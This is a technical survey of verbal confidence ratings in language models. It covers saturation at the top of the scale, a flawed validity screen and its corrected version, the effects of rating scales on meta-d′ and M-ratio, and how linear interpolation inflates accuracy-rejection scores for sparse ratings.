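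The ceiling rates cover only the replies with a readable number. The parser found no number in 18.8% of the right answers and 10.1% of the wrong ones. When Cacioli counted these replies as at the ceiling, the mean ceiling rate rose to 92.7%. Even if none of them had been at the ceiling, the rate would have stayed above roughly 70%, so the missing ratings can't explain the saturation. The AUROCs are less reliable, because this many missing ratings can shift them considerably in either direction.

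### An AUROC above 0.5 from nearly identical ratings

As with Probe C in the ten-question example, nearly identical ratings can still give an AUROC above chance if the exceptions fall mostly on wrong answers. Suppose that a model uses only two ratings. Let $u_W$ be the share of its wrong answers that get the lower rating and $u_R$ the share of its right answers that do. The AUROC formula then simplifies to

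$$\mathrm{AUROC}=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,(u_W-u_R).$$

Suppose a model answers 120 of 200 questions correctly. It gives a confidence of 95 for 184 answers and 70 for the other 16, of which 14 are wrong and 2 are right. The ceiling rate is 92%, close to the average in Cacioli's study. The lower rating goes to $u_W=14/80=0.175$ of the wrong answers and $u_R=2/120=0.017$ of the right ones, so the AUROC is 0.579.

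These rare low ratings are useful, since a person who checks the 16 answers will find 14 mistakes. But the other 66 mistakes are among the 184 answers rated 95, only 64% of which are correct. Because those answers all have the same rating, it can't be used to choose which of them to check.

With only two ratings, an AUROC of 0.683 requires wrong answers to get the lower one 37 percentage points more often than right answers. Real models can also reach this AUROC by varying their ratings within the top band, because the ceiling rate counts every number from 95 to 100. A model that wrote 100 when right and 95 when wrong would have a ceiling rate of 100% and an AUROC of 1. Cacioli plausibly attributes the AUROCs to the few ratings below the ceiling, but differences within the top band may have contributed.

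### The validity screen

Clinical personality questionnaires include scales that detect problems such as a respondent answering "true" to everything. Clinicians read these scales first and disregard the rest of the results if the answers look unreliable. *Before You Interpret the Profile* (Cacioli, 2026) adapts this procedure to language models on the grounds that the data have the same form. It doesn't assume that models have personalities.

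The screen needs a confidence rating and a right-or-wrong mark for each answer. In the saturation study, a confidence of 50 or more counts as high and anything lower counts as low. Combining high or low confidence with right or wrong answers gives four cells. The numbers here are from a made-up example with 200 answers.

| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| High confidence (50 or more) | a = 118 | b = 77 |
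| Low confidence (below 50) | c = 2 | d = 3 |

The screen then goes through these steps:

1. **Degeneracy check.** If the model used fewer than three distinct values, or if more than 95% of the answers are in the same row, the verdict is Invalid and the screen stops.
2. **Cell counts.** If any cell has fewer than five answers, the verdict is Insufficient.
3. **$F_p = c/(a+c)$**, the share of right answers with low confidence. The verdict is Invalid if $F_p$ is at least 0.50 and the lower end of its confidence interval is above 0.40.
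4. **$L = b/(b+d)$**, the share of wrong answers with high confidence. The verdict is Invalid if $L$ is at least 0.95 and the lower end of its interval is above 0.90.
5. **$RBS = F_p-(1-L)$**, the rate of low confidence on right answers minus the rate on wrong ones. A positive value means that confidence points the wrong way. The verdict is Invalid if $RBS$ is above 0.05 and its interval excludes zero.

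If a value crosses its threshold but the interval is too wide to confirm the crossing, the verdict is Indeterminate. A model that crosses no threshold is Valid.

In the example, 195 of 200 answers (97.5%) have high confidence, so the model fails the degeneracy check. The other quantities are $L=77/80=0.96$, $F_p=2/120=0.02$ and $RBS=-0.02$. Low confidence is slightly more common on wrong answers than on right ones, but the model still gave high confidence on 77 of its 80 wrong answers.

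The same 200 answers can get three different verdicts, depending on the order of the steps. Without the degeneracy check, the cells with 2 and 3 answers would make the result Insufficient. Without either the degeneracy check or the cell counts, $L$ would cross its threshold, but the verdict would be Indeterminate because the lower end of its 95% interval is 0.895, just below 0.90.

### Where the screen goes wrong

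A model that writes 95 whenever it is right and 60 whenever it is wrong would have an AUROC of 1, and any threshold between 60 and 95 would catch every mistake. The screen would still classify it as Invalid, because both ratings are above 50 and so every answer lands in the top row. The model also breaks the rule about distinct values, but it would still be Invalid if its ratings were spread over 90 to 99 for right answers and 60 to 69 for wrong ones.

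The degeneracy check can also fail a model for being accurate. A model that gets 97 of 100 questions right and gives low confidence only to the three wrong answers has 97% of its ratings in the top row, so it fails even though its ratings are flawless. This problem hardly affects the saturation study, because most of its models got 59% to 76% of the questions right, and good ratings would have put far more than 5% of their answers in the bottom row.

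Random ratings, however, could pass the screen. *Before You Interpret the Profile* tested it on simulated models, including one that gave high confidence to a random 80% of its answers. The screen classified this model as Valid, and Cacioli counted that as a correct result, although such ratings contain no information about which answers are right.

All seven models in the saturation study failed at the degeneracy check, so the verdict of seven invalid out of seven means only that each model rated more than 95% of its answers at 50 or above. A developer can tell from this that a threshold of 50 would be useless for these models, but not whether a threshold of 90 or 95 would work. Llama 3.1 8B, with an AUROC of 0.683, got the same verdict as Qwen 2.5 3B, with 0.527. One of the seven had an $L$ of 0.949, which would have passed the fourth step. Cacioli also reports that the verdicts were the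 same on random halves of the questions, which is expected when nearly every rating is on the same side of the cut. The ceiling rates and AUROCs are better evidence than the verdicts. They show that ratings crowd at the top of the scale and that discrimination ranges from very weak to modest.

The second version of *Screen Before You Interpret* (Cacioli, 2026) corrects many of these faults. The 95% rule is now only a warning. The rule on cell counts is gone, because a model that is always confident leaves the low-confidence cells empty, and the rule then kept the screen from giving the intended verdict. A model now counts as Valid only if its confidence tracks correctness, with the whole interval for $RBS$ below zero. In simulations, the old rules passed the random 80% rater about half the time, and the new rules pass it 2% to 3% of the time.

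The corrected version also includes tests of several cut points between high and low confidence. It uses three sets of answers, from large models as well as small ones. MMLU is a collection of multiple-choice exam questions.

| Ratings | Invalid with the cut at 50 | Valid with the cut at 90 to 95 |
|---|---|---|
| 33 models, up to 1,500 MMLU questions each | 24 of 33 | 28 to 29 of 33 |
| 20 models, up to 500 MMLU questions each | 9 of 20 | 14 to 15 of 20 |
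| 11 models of Yang and colleagues on ten benchmarks | 94 of 110 combinations | about half |

In the first set, the median model gave a confidence of 90 or more on 91% of the questions, so a cut at 50 put nearly all its answers on the same side. Cacioli now recommends choosing one cut in advance, ideally the threshold the deployed system will use. With a cut at 90, the imaginary model that writes 95 and 60 passes easily.

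However, a model can pass the screen even when its confidence barely distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. Gemma 3 12B is Valid with a cut at 95 in both MMLU sets, although its AUROC in the larger one is 0.505. The corrected screen also needs at least 35 errors to classify a model as Invalid for constant high confidence, even if the model was highly confident in all of them. The minimum rises to 97 errors if $L$ is 0.96 and 139 if $L$ is 0.95. The made-up example, with 80 errors and an $L$ of 0.96, would now be Indeterminate.

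The saturation study cited an earlier comparison as independent evidence that its screen has predictive value. In that comparison, models ruled Invalid had a mean AUROC of 0.357, against 0.624 for Valid ones. The corrected version describes the comparison as close to circular, because the screen and the AUROC used the same answers and largely the same ratings. When confidence has only two levels, the AUROC is exactly $(1-RBS)/2$, so the two must agree. A software error that recorded 71 refusals by DeepSeek-R1 as confident wrong answers also produced some of the most dramatic results. The saturation study has its own data, so this error doesn't affect its ceiling rates, but the claim that its screen had passed an independent test is no longer supported.

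### The ten-category prompt

Cacioli also tested whether words would work better than numbers. A second prompt offered ten categories, from "No chance" (0.0–0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9–1.0). The registered prediction was that at least two models would stop being Invalid, but none did, and accuracy collapsed.

| Model | Replies with a readable category | Right answers among those replies |
|---|---|---|
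| Llama 3 8B | 96.2% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.7% | 65.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 99.8% | 2.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 96.0% | 4.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 99.4% | 0.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 99.8% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 13.5% | 25.4% |

According to the abstract, accuracy fell below 5% in six models, but the table shows five. Cacioli concludes that the prompt disrupted the models' ability to answer questions and suggests the ten-category format, its wording or the ban on reasoning as possible reasons.

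A simpler explanation is that the models may have followed the prompt literally. The printed instruction is to classify confidence according to "how likely the answer above is to be correct", but the prompt contains no answer and no request for one. A model that followed this instruction literally would reply with only a category, and a program looking for the answer to the trivia question would mark it wrong. The results fit this explanation well, since the five models with almost no right answers gave a readable category, as instructed, in at least 96% of their replies.

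*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) uses the same wording, but its prompt first shows the question and the model's earlier answer. With this prompt, Qwen 2.5 7B, which got 0.8% of the questions right in Cacioli's version, had an ECE of 0.06 and an AUROC of 0.65. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) also places the question, its options and the model's previous answer before these ten categories.

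If the printed prompt is complete, the experiment didn't test whether categories reduce saturation, so its negative result isn't evidence against them. The result for Qwen 2.5 7B is more informative because it suggests that at least one small model can give usable ratings in words. However, Kumaran and colleagues used categories where Cacioli's probe used numbers, and they also asked for the rating in a separate call, so either difference could have helped.

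### Whether the information is lost

Cacioli reports a rank correlation of 0.50 between the difficulty of each question and its mean confidence across the models. Since this mean is an average of the stated numbers, those numbers must contain some information about individual questions. Cacioli instead uses the correlation to argue that the models have this information but that it "does not survive" when they put their confidence into words.

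Each model may write 95 after nearly every answer and give lower ratings on only a few questions. If the models tend to do this on the same hard questions, the average over seven models will separate hard questions from easy ones better than any one model does. A rank correlation ignores the size of the differences, so an average of 94 ranks below an average of 95 just as an average of 40 does. The result shows that small models' rare low ratings aren't random. It does not measure what the models represent internally, which requires access to their activations.

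Cacioli also compared stated confidence with the log-probability of the answer using $R^2$, which is 1 when one quantity predicts the other perfectly, 0 when the prediction is no better than always guessing the average, and negative when it is worse. The median $R^2$ was 0.06. The mean was −0.60, mostly because of Qwen 2.5 3B, whose ratings varied so little that its $R^2$ was −4.61. $R^2$ is unstable when ratings hardly vary, so this is weak evidence that the two measures are unrelated.

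The reasoning model's ratings did vary systematically. In its 409 readable replies, confidence tended to be lower when the written reasoning was longer (correlation −0.41, or −0.36 after Cacioli allowed for question difficulty). Long reasoning may itself lower the rating. Alternatively, the model may both write more and rate itself lower on questions it finds hard, and a question's overall difficulty may not fully capture how hard the model finds it.

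### Near-constant ratings in other studies

Other tests have found small models whose ratings are even less informative than those in the saturation study. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (Pandey, Pandey and Raghu, 2026) examined the on-device model of roughly 3 billion parameters that Apple offers to app developers. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) tested Gemma 3 4B on 1,000 TriviaQA questions that were not in the saturation study. The results for Gemma 3 1B and Qwen 1.5 7B come from the corrected version of the screen.

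| Model | Questions | Stated confidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's on-device model | TriviaQA and Global-MMLU | mean of 98.8 | 0.47 |
| Gemma 3 1B | MMLU | exactly 100 on 96% of questions | 0.50 |
| Gemma 3 4B | TriviaQA | ceiling rate of 97.7% | 0.55 |
| Qwen 1.5 7B | ten benchmarks | at most six distinct values per benchmark | 0.50 on average |

Pandey and colleagues put the same questions to three other small models and found AUROCs of 0.47 for Gemma 3 4B, 0.50 for Ministral 3B and 0.52 for Llama 3.2 3B. They marked answers by exact match after standardizing the text, which can count a correct answer as wrong when its phrasing differs from the key. Such errors would push every AUROC toward 0.5. Still, their figure for Gemma 3 4B is near the 0.55 on TriviaQA and the 0.53 that Cacioli found on MMLU, so its ratings were close to useless on three tests with different questions and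 scoring.

The study of Apple's model also included 110 questions with a false premise, such as a request for a property of something that doesn't exist. The model answered 69% of them as if the premise were true, with a confidence of at least 80. The rate was 26% for Gemma, 13% for Llama and 7% for Ministral. These questions had no right answer, so high confidence could not be justified by a model usually knowing the facts, as it might be for ordinary factual questions.

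Greedy decoding could cause some of the saturation, because it always outputs the most probable number. Pandey and colleagues reran the three comparison models with random sampling at a temperature of 0.7, and the models' ECE and rates of confident mistakes changed by at most 3.5 percentage points. Sampling therefore did little to reduce their overconfidence.

The prompt seems to matter more. In Yang and colleagues' data, 19% to 60% of model-benchmark combinations fail the corrected screen at a cut of 90, depending on which of the 17 prompts they used. Because a model's answers can be nearly constant under one prompt and less so under another, saturation is a property of the model, prompt and task together.

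### Why a constant is worse than a miscalibrated rating

If a constant rating is too high, subtracting the excess can bring the expected calibration error (ECE) to zero, but the adjusted rating is still the same for every answer, like the ratings from Probe A. No formula applied only to the rating can show which answers are wrong, because it would give the same result for every answer.

Recalibration can only use differences that already exist between ratings. For example, a developer could map Probe B's ratings of 95 and 90 to 100% and 0%. Shen proves that a strictly increasing rescaling does not change which combinations of coverage and risk are achievable. When ratings are near-constant, recalibration can make proper use of the few low ones but cannot separate the answers in the large group at the ceiling.

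### Possible causes of saturation

One proposed cause is the text that models learn from. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that a model learns how people express confidence but not how often they are right when they do. This is plausible, but the paper doesn't test it. It also doesn't explain why ratings cluster at 95 or 100, since people express doubt in writing too.

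Another possible explanation is preference training, in which developers adjust a model toward the replies that people like best. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating the Confidence of Large Language Models by Eliciting Fidelity*, suggest that this training may make models overconfident in the probabilities they assign to answer tokens, because it rewards preferred replies instead of matching how often answers occur in the original training text. They also observe that various models keep giving the same few expressions of high confidence, but they don't attribute this to preference training. A direct test would ask the same model for ratings before and after the training. This comparison was impossible in Cacioli's study because the base version of Llama 3 8B, which had not been trained to follow instructions, didn't state a confidence at all.

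There is better evidence that asking for a number is part of the problem. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) presented a model with situations in which it should have been uncertain. The model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of them when it replied in words, in 27% when it could decline to answer, and in 80% when it had to choose a number on a scale where 5 meant certain. It put most of the probability on the token "5" even in the uncertain situations. A general lack of self-knowledge can't explain such a large difference, because the same model did much better in words. It is unclear from these figures whether the model habitually writes "5" or habitually claims certainty when asked for a score. Reversing the scale, so that 5 means a pure guess, would help separate the two.

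Research on model internals suggests that the high rating comes from the answer itself. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) identifies components that set the stated confidence based on the answer the model has committed to, largely regardless of whether that answer is correct. When the researchers replaced the answer with a plausible wrong one, confidence changed about as much as when they replaced it with the true one. This explains how a wrong answer can get a high rating, but not how training produced these components.

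Cacioli tested the effect of nearly constant training examples by training Gemma 3 4B on 1,107 of its own answers, most of them with a target confidence of 95%. The ceiling rate rose from 97.7% to 98.4%, and the AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509. If almost every example has the same number, the model can do well in training by writing that number and ignoring the question. The same may happen in ordinary training if the examples rarely include a low rating. Gemma was already saturated before the experiment, so the result shows only that such examples preserve saturation, not that they caused it.

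## Few distinct values and the choice of scale

Ratings may take only a few distinct values even when they don't cluster at the top of the scale. This leaves few thresholds to choose from. Most of the evidence on this comes from models with more than 14 billion parameters, and the tests of different scales include only one small model.

### Writing a number token by token

A tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, determines how many steps a model takes to write a number. The tokenizer of Alibaba's Qwen models splits numbers into single digits, so a Qwen model writes 95 in two steps, the 9 and then the 5. Llama 3's tokenizer has a token for every number of up to three digits, so a Llama 3 model writes 95 in one step. In both cases, greedy decoding exaggerates any difference in probability between tokens. If "95" has a probability of 0.3 and "92", "93", "94" and "96" have 0.15 each,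 the model writes 95 every time.

Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, measured token probabilities in two large models, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3 235B. Among the most likely tokens for a rating from 0 to 100, multiples of five accounted for 92.4% of the probability in Llama and 94.1% in Qwen. Dai and Wang suggest that round numbers dominate because they are common in training text, which is plausible, but they didn't count numbers in any training data. They also report that the token probabilities correlate strongly with the share of round ratings, as expected, because the model picks its ratings from those probabilities. Random sampling reduces the share of round ratings only slightly. On MMLU, multiples of five fell from 94.2% of GPT-5.2's ratings with greedy decoding to 88.1% at a temperature of 1.

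### Fifteen to 28 values out of 101

Dai and Wang gave six large models 1,000 MMLU questions, 1,319 arithmetic problems from GSM8K and 817 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA. For each question, they asked for an answer and a whole-number confidence rating from 0 to 100.

| Model | Most common value | Three commonest values | Distinct values | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 (42.1%) | 85.3% | 21 | 0.88 |
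| Llama 4 Maverick | 90 (35.6%) | 78.2% | 28 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3 235B | 95 (51.2%) | 88.6% | 19 | 0.82 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 90 (38.9%) | 81.5% | 24 | 0.80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 (68.4%) | 92.1% | 17 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3 30B | 100 (55.8%) | 90.3% | 15 | 0.74 |

Three values account for 78% to 92% of each model's ratings, yet the AUROCs are well above those of the saturated small models. Ratings with so few distinct values can therefore still separate right answers from wrong ones, even if a reader can't read them as literal probabilities of being correct. When Qwen3 30B gave a rating of 100, its answer was right 75% of the time on MMLU, 71% on GSM8K and 67% on TruthfulQA.

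Some of the paper's figures don't agree with each other. The average accuracies are 2 to 4 percentage points higher than the means of the results for the three question sets. The paper gives the entropy of Gemini's ratings as 0.95 bits, which is too low for the shares in the table. Even if we counted the second and third most common values as one value and all the rarer ones as another, the entropy would be 1.16 bits. Small differences between conditions in this study therefore call for some caution.

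### What meta-d′ and M-ratio measure

To compare scales, Dai and Wang used two measures from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how well people tell two things apart. Suppose the task is to decide whether a film review is positive or negative. The theory assumes that each review produces some internal evidence, a number drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The mean is higher for positive reviews than for negative ones, and the distance between the two means is called d′:

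$$d'=z(\text{hit rate})-z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

The hit rate is the share of positive reviews that the observer calls positive, and the false-alarm rate is the share of negative reviews that it calls positive. The function $z$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. A d′ of 0 means the observer does no better than chance, and an unbiased observer with a d′ of 2 gets 84% of the reviews right.

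The observer can also use the evidence to rate its confidence, giving high ratings when the evidence is far from the dividing line. The larger d′ is, the better these ratings can separate right answers from wrong ones, so the AUROC tends to be higher on easier tasks even if the observer is no better at judging itself. Maniscalco and Lau introduced meta-d′ in 2012 to correct for this. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, describe it as the d′ an ideal observer would need to produce the observed confidence ratings. M-ratio is meta-d′ divided by d′. A value of 1 means the ratings use all the evidence behind the answers, and 0.7 means 30% of it is lost.

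Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, show why the correction can matter. They gave GPT-5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Mistral Medium three two-choice tasks and found M-ratios from about 0.65 to 0.90. AUROC largely followed d′ (rank correlation 0.9). DeepSeek's AUROC for judging the sentiment of film reviews was higher than Mistral's for telling spoken sentences from written ones, but DeepSeek's M-ratio was lower.

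The formula that Dai and Wang print for meta-d′ is simpler. They rescale the ratings to run from 0 to 1, count everything above a cut of 0.9 or 0.95 as high confidence, and compute

$$z(H_2)-z(F_2),$$

where $H_2$ is the share of right answers with high confidence and $F_2$ the share of wrong answers with high confidence. Fleming and Lau call this quantity type 2 d′ and advise against it. It assumes that the evidence behind right answers and the evidence behind wrong answers are both normally distributed with equal variance, which can't be true if the evidence for the two kinds of review is.

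An ideal observer with a d′ of 2 and no bias toward either answer illustrates the problem. Its true M-ratio is 1 by definition. The cases in the table differ only in how far the evidence must be from the dividing line for the observer to report high confidence.

| Distance required | Answers with high confidence | $H_2$ | $F_2$ | Type 2 d′ | Type 2 d′ divided by 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 76% | 0.82 | 0.42 | 1.12 | 0.56 |
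| 1 | 52% | 0.59 | 0.14 | 1.30 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 16% | 0.19 | 0.01 | 1.50 | 0.75 |

The simplified ratio rises from 0.56 to 0.75 only because the observer becomes more reluctant to report high confidence. A new confidence scale could easily have the same effect on a language model.

The denominator, Dai and Wang's printed d′, also uses the confidence ratings, but with a different cut, so it doesn't measure ability at the task. If the two cuts were the same, the ratio would always be 1. A remark about how they derive the cuts suggests that their code may do more than the formulas. But even the full method wouldn't fit their questions well, because it assumes a choice between two alternatives and none of the three question sets is limited to such choices.

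### The advantage of a 0–20 scale

Dai and Wang tested five scales that all start at 0. For this test they added Llama 3 8B, the only small model in the study. Among the models with a published design, it is also the only dense one, meaning that it uses all its parameters for every token. Qwen3 30B uses about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token, but the computer has to store all of them.

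| M-ratio as reported | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–20 | 0–50 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Average of seven models | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.76 |

The 0–20 scale gave the best results for all seven models, and Dai and Wang report that each gain over 0–100 was statistically significant. In GPT-5.2 and Llama 4 Maverick, the gain was the same at temperatures of 0, 0.3 and 1. It also held in GPT-5.2 when the prompt told the model to act as a forecaster or swapped the meanings of the scale's two ends.

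The 21 values from 0 to 20 correspond exactly to the 21 multiples of five from 0 to 100, which the models already used for most of their ratings, so finer resolution can't be the reason. The scale may still help because a model that always writes 95 may not write 19 as consistently. Dai and Wang point out that the share of multiples of five drops on the shorter scale, from 94% to 61% in GPT-5.2. But this is weak evidence of such an effect, because 90 and 95 become 18 and 19, which aren't multiples of five. The share could therefore drop even if GPT-5.2 expressed exactly the same confidence as before.

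The models may also give lower ratings on the 0–20 scale. ECE was lower on that scale for all six large models, for example 0.15 instead of 0.17 for Qwen3 30B, as expected if overconfident models became more cautious. For the ideal observer, lower ratings alone can raise the reported M-ratio by as much as the scale did. An AUROC for each scale would help settle the matter, but Dai and Wang report it only for 0–100.

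For Llama 3 8B, only the M-ratio and meta-d′ are reported, averaged over the three question sets. Its M-ratio was 11% higher on the 0–20 scale than on the 0–100 scale (0.79 versus 0.71), but its meta-d′ was only 6% higher (1.48 versus 1.40). Dividing meta-d′ by the M-ratio gives a d′ of about 1.87 on the 0–20 scale and 1.97 on the 0–100 scale, so roughly half the improvement in M-ratio seems to come from a lower d′, which is the ratio's denominator. A developer can easily try a 0–20 scale, but this result is too weak to assume that it will help a small model.

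### Is AUROC the safer measure?

Cacioli (2026), in *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models*, concludes that AUROC is stable when the numerical precision of a model's weights changes, but M-ratio isn't. Cacioli ran Llama 3 8B on the same 3,000 trivia questions with its weights compressed to about 5 bits each and again at 16 bits, using the log-probability of the model's answer as its confidence. The M-ratio for questions on arts and literature was 0.61 at 5 bits, the lowest of four subjects, and 1.54 at 16 bits, the highest. The four subjects ranked in the same order by AUROC both times.

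The AUROCs changed by up to 0.04, and history and geography were almost tied at 16 bits (0.672 and 0.668), so their order could easily have been reversed. Several values of d′ were below 0.5, and dividing by such small numbers makes M-ratio erratic. The experiment is a good reason to distrust small differences in M-ratio, but it doesn't test whether a 0–20 scale is better than a 0–100 scale.

Cacioli has since stopped using M-ratio for open questions. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, argues that such questions involve no choice between two alternatives, so d′ and meta-d′ both have to come from the same table of confidence and correctness. Their ratio is then close to 1 by construction, and any departure from 1 mostly reflects whether confidence is more spread out on right answers or on wrong ones. The replacement is the share of the uncertainty about correctness that confidence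 removes:

$$\frac{I(\text{correct};\,\text{confidence})}{H(\text{correct})}$$

Here $I$ is the mutual information and $H$ the entropy. The ratio is 0 for Probe A in the ten-question example and 1 for Probe B. It would also be 1 if Probe B's two ratings were swapped, because mutual information does not depend on the order of the ratings. An experimenter would still need the AUROC to find out whether higher ratings go with right answers.

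### Raised lower bounds and odd ranges

Dai and Wang also tested scales that started at 20, 40 and 60 and ended at 100. They stated in each prompt that the lowest number meant no confidence. Ratings still stayed near the top, although a model that followed the instruction on a 60–100 scale would write 80 where it had written 50 before. The middle 90% of Qwen3 30B's ratings covered 7.8% of the 0–100 scale (about 8 points) but only 3.1% of the 60–100 scale (little more than 1 point). Its reported M-ratio fell from 0.62 to 0.43, and GPT-5.2's fell from 0.92 to 0.69.

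Part of this fall may come from the measure. On a 60–100 scale, a rating of 95 rescales to 0.875, which is below the 0.9 cut, so it counts as low confidence. On the other three scales, it is above the cut. This could affect GPT-5.2 and Qwen3 235B, which write 95 more often than any other number. It is less likely to affect Qwen3 30B, whose usual rating of 100 counts as high on every scale.

Models mostly kept writing multiples of five even when the rating scale had unusual endpoints. With ranges of 0–73, 7–79 and 14–86, between 68% and 83% of the ratings were multiples of five. On a 3–38 scale, where only 7 of the 36 possible values are multiples of five, the share was 58% to 68%. The share of ratings clearly outside that range ran from 8.6% in GPT-5.2 to 21.2% in Qwen3 30B.

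Reducing the top of the scale from 100 to 97 lowered every model's M-ratio by about 0.02, and Dai and Wang conclude that 100 is an especially strong anchor. They count a rating as out of range only if it falls outside the scale by more than 5% of the scale's width. On the 0–97 scale that margin is 4.85 points, so a reply of 100 isn't counted. Their low violation rates, at most 1.2%, therefore don't show whether the models stopped writing 100. The tests of raised bounds and odd ranges included no small models.

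### Eight values and a missing threshold

Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, examined how sparse scores affect the choice of a threshold. On SST-2 film reviews, Qwen3 32B used only eight confidence values: 60, 65, 70, 75, 85, 90, 95 and 98. More than half of its ratings were 95.

Suppose a developer wants at least 98% accuracy on the labels the system accepts. One threshold rejects 23.6% of the reviews and gives 97.9% accuracy on the rest. The next rejects 39.7% and gives 98.7%. No threshold lies between them, so the developer must send another 16% of the reviews to a person to gain 0.8 percentage points of accuracy.

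The example is real, but the 98% target makes it look worse than it is. The percentages imply about 14 errors among the 665 reviews accepted at the lower threshold, and one fewer error would have put accuracy just above 98%. The developer could also reject a random sixth of the roughly 140 tied reviews between the two thresholds, which would bring expected accuracy to 98% with about 26% of all reviews rejected.

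Ratings still clustered on a few values when the scale was shorter. When Merdjanovska and colleagues asked for a rating from 0 to 9, Qwen3 32B used seven values, mostly 8 and 9. Written reasoning before the answer also made little difference. Across four classification datasets, the five most common values made up 92% of the ratings without reasoning and 89% with it.

### How linear interpolation inflates sparse scores

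An accuracy-rejection curve plots the accuracy of the accepted answers against the share of answers rejected, with the lowest-rated answers rejected first. The area under the curve (AUARC) summarizes it in one number. When a model uses only a few distinct ratings, the curve has only a few points, and the area depends on how the experimenter fills in the gaps between them.

For example, a model might give ten answers, each with a different rating, and get seven right. Ranked from lowest rating to highest, the first, fourth and eighth answers are wrong. A coarser scale might then give the lowest four answers a rating of 80 and the other six a rating of 95. Accuracy on the accepted answers is 7/10 if the system accepts everything and 5/6 if it rejects the four answers rated 80. By convention, accuracy is 1 if it rejects everything.

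Linear interpolation joins these three points with straight lines, as if accuracy rose steadily between them:

$$0.4\times\frac{0.700+0.833}{2}+0.6\times\frac{0.833+1}{2}=0.857$$

Stepwise interpolation keeps accuracy at its current level until the next threshold:

$$0.4\times0.700+0.6\times0.833=0.780$$

The last column of the table shows what happens if the model gives all ten answers the same rating.

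| | Ten values | Two values | One value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| AUARC, linear | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| AUARC, stepwise | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.70 |

With linear interpolation, a constant rating, which carries no information, scores higher than ten distinct and moderately informative ratings. The constant rating's curve has only two points, the model's accuracy when nothing is rejected and a value of 1, set by convention, when everything is rejected. The straight line between them shows accuracy gains that no threshold can achieve. For any constant rating, the area under this line is halfway between the accuracy and 1.

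Merdjanovska and colleagues found that published code often uses the linear method. They compared five confidence measures for Qwen3 32B, averaging the results over the four datasets. Consistency sampling measures the share of repeated answers that agree, so with four answers it has at most four possible values. Top-2 verbalization asks for two guesses with a probability for each, and verbalization sampling averages four stated confidences.

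| Confidence measure | AUARC, linear | AUARC, stepwise |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency sampling | 0.808 | 0.683 |
| Stated confidence | 0.758 | 0.713 |
| Top-2 verbalization | 0.757 | 0.731 |
| Verbalization sampling | 0.741 | 0.734 |
| Probability of the label token | 0.723 | 0.723 |

Consistency sampling falls from first place to last, while the token probability, which takes a different value for almost every answer, doesn't change. Under the linear method, a constant rating would have scored about 0.83, even higher than consistency sampling. This estimate is based on random confidence's AUARC of 0.652, which should be close to the model's accuracy.

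Merdjanovska and colleagues recommend stepwise interpolation as the standard. It is much closer than linear interpolation to what a developer can achieve, although it is slightly too strict if the developer is willing to reject tied answers at random. In the two-value example, random rejection gives an average area of about 0.80, compared with 0.78 for stepwise and 0.86 for linear interpolation. For a constant rating, random rejection and stepwise interpolation both give 0.70.

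### Weighting the digits by their probability

To get more distinct values from the same reply, Merdjanovska and colleagues replace each written digit with its expected value. If $P(x_1=d)$ is the probability that the tens digit is $d$, and $P(x_2=d)$ the probability that the units digit is $d$, the confidence is

$$\sum_{d=0}^{9}10d\,P(x_1=d)+\sum_{d=0}^{9}d\,P(x_2=d).$$

Suppose a model rates its confidence at 95. For the tens digit, it gave 9 a probability of 0.7, 8 a probability of 0.2 and 6 a probability of 0.1, so the weighted tens value is 63 + 16 + 6 = 85. For the units digit, it gave 5 a probability of 0.8 and 0 a probability of 0.2, so the weighted units value is 4. The weighted confidence is the sum of the two, 89.

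The formula treats the two digits as independent, but the units probabilities are those that apply after a 9. The model might follow an 8 or a 6 with a different digit. Suppose the expected units digit would be 1 after an 8 and 0 after a 6. The exact expected value is then

$$0.7\times94+0.2\times81+0.1\times60=88.0,$$

so the approximation is off by one point. The error can't exceed 9 times the probability of the tens digits that the model didn't write, which is 2.7 points here. Merdjanovska and colleagues accept this error because commercial interfaces return probabilities only for the text that the model actually wrote. Someone running an open model locally can avoid it by feeding in each possible tens digit and reading the units probabilities that follow.

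The formula handles only two digits, so if a model puts nearly all its probability on 100, the formula returns roughly 10. Qwen3 32B never wrote 100 on SST-2, but some small models write it after almost every answer, and for them the formula needs a separate term for 100. The method also requires each digit to be its own token. Llama 3's tokenizer can encode a whole number as one token, so it is simpler to multiply each number by its probability and add up the results, much as Lin and colleagues did with GPT-3's five most likely tokens.

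For Qwen3 32B, the method raised the number of distinct values from at most 12 per dataset to between 630 and 2,227. The average stepwise AUARC rose from 0.713 to 0.736, about the same as the 0.734 from averaging four sampled ratings, which takes four times as much compute. On SST-2, the method reached 98% accuracy by rejecting 28.1% of the reviews instead of 39.7%.

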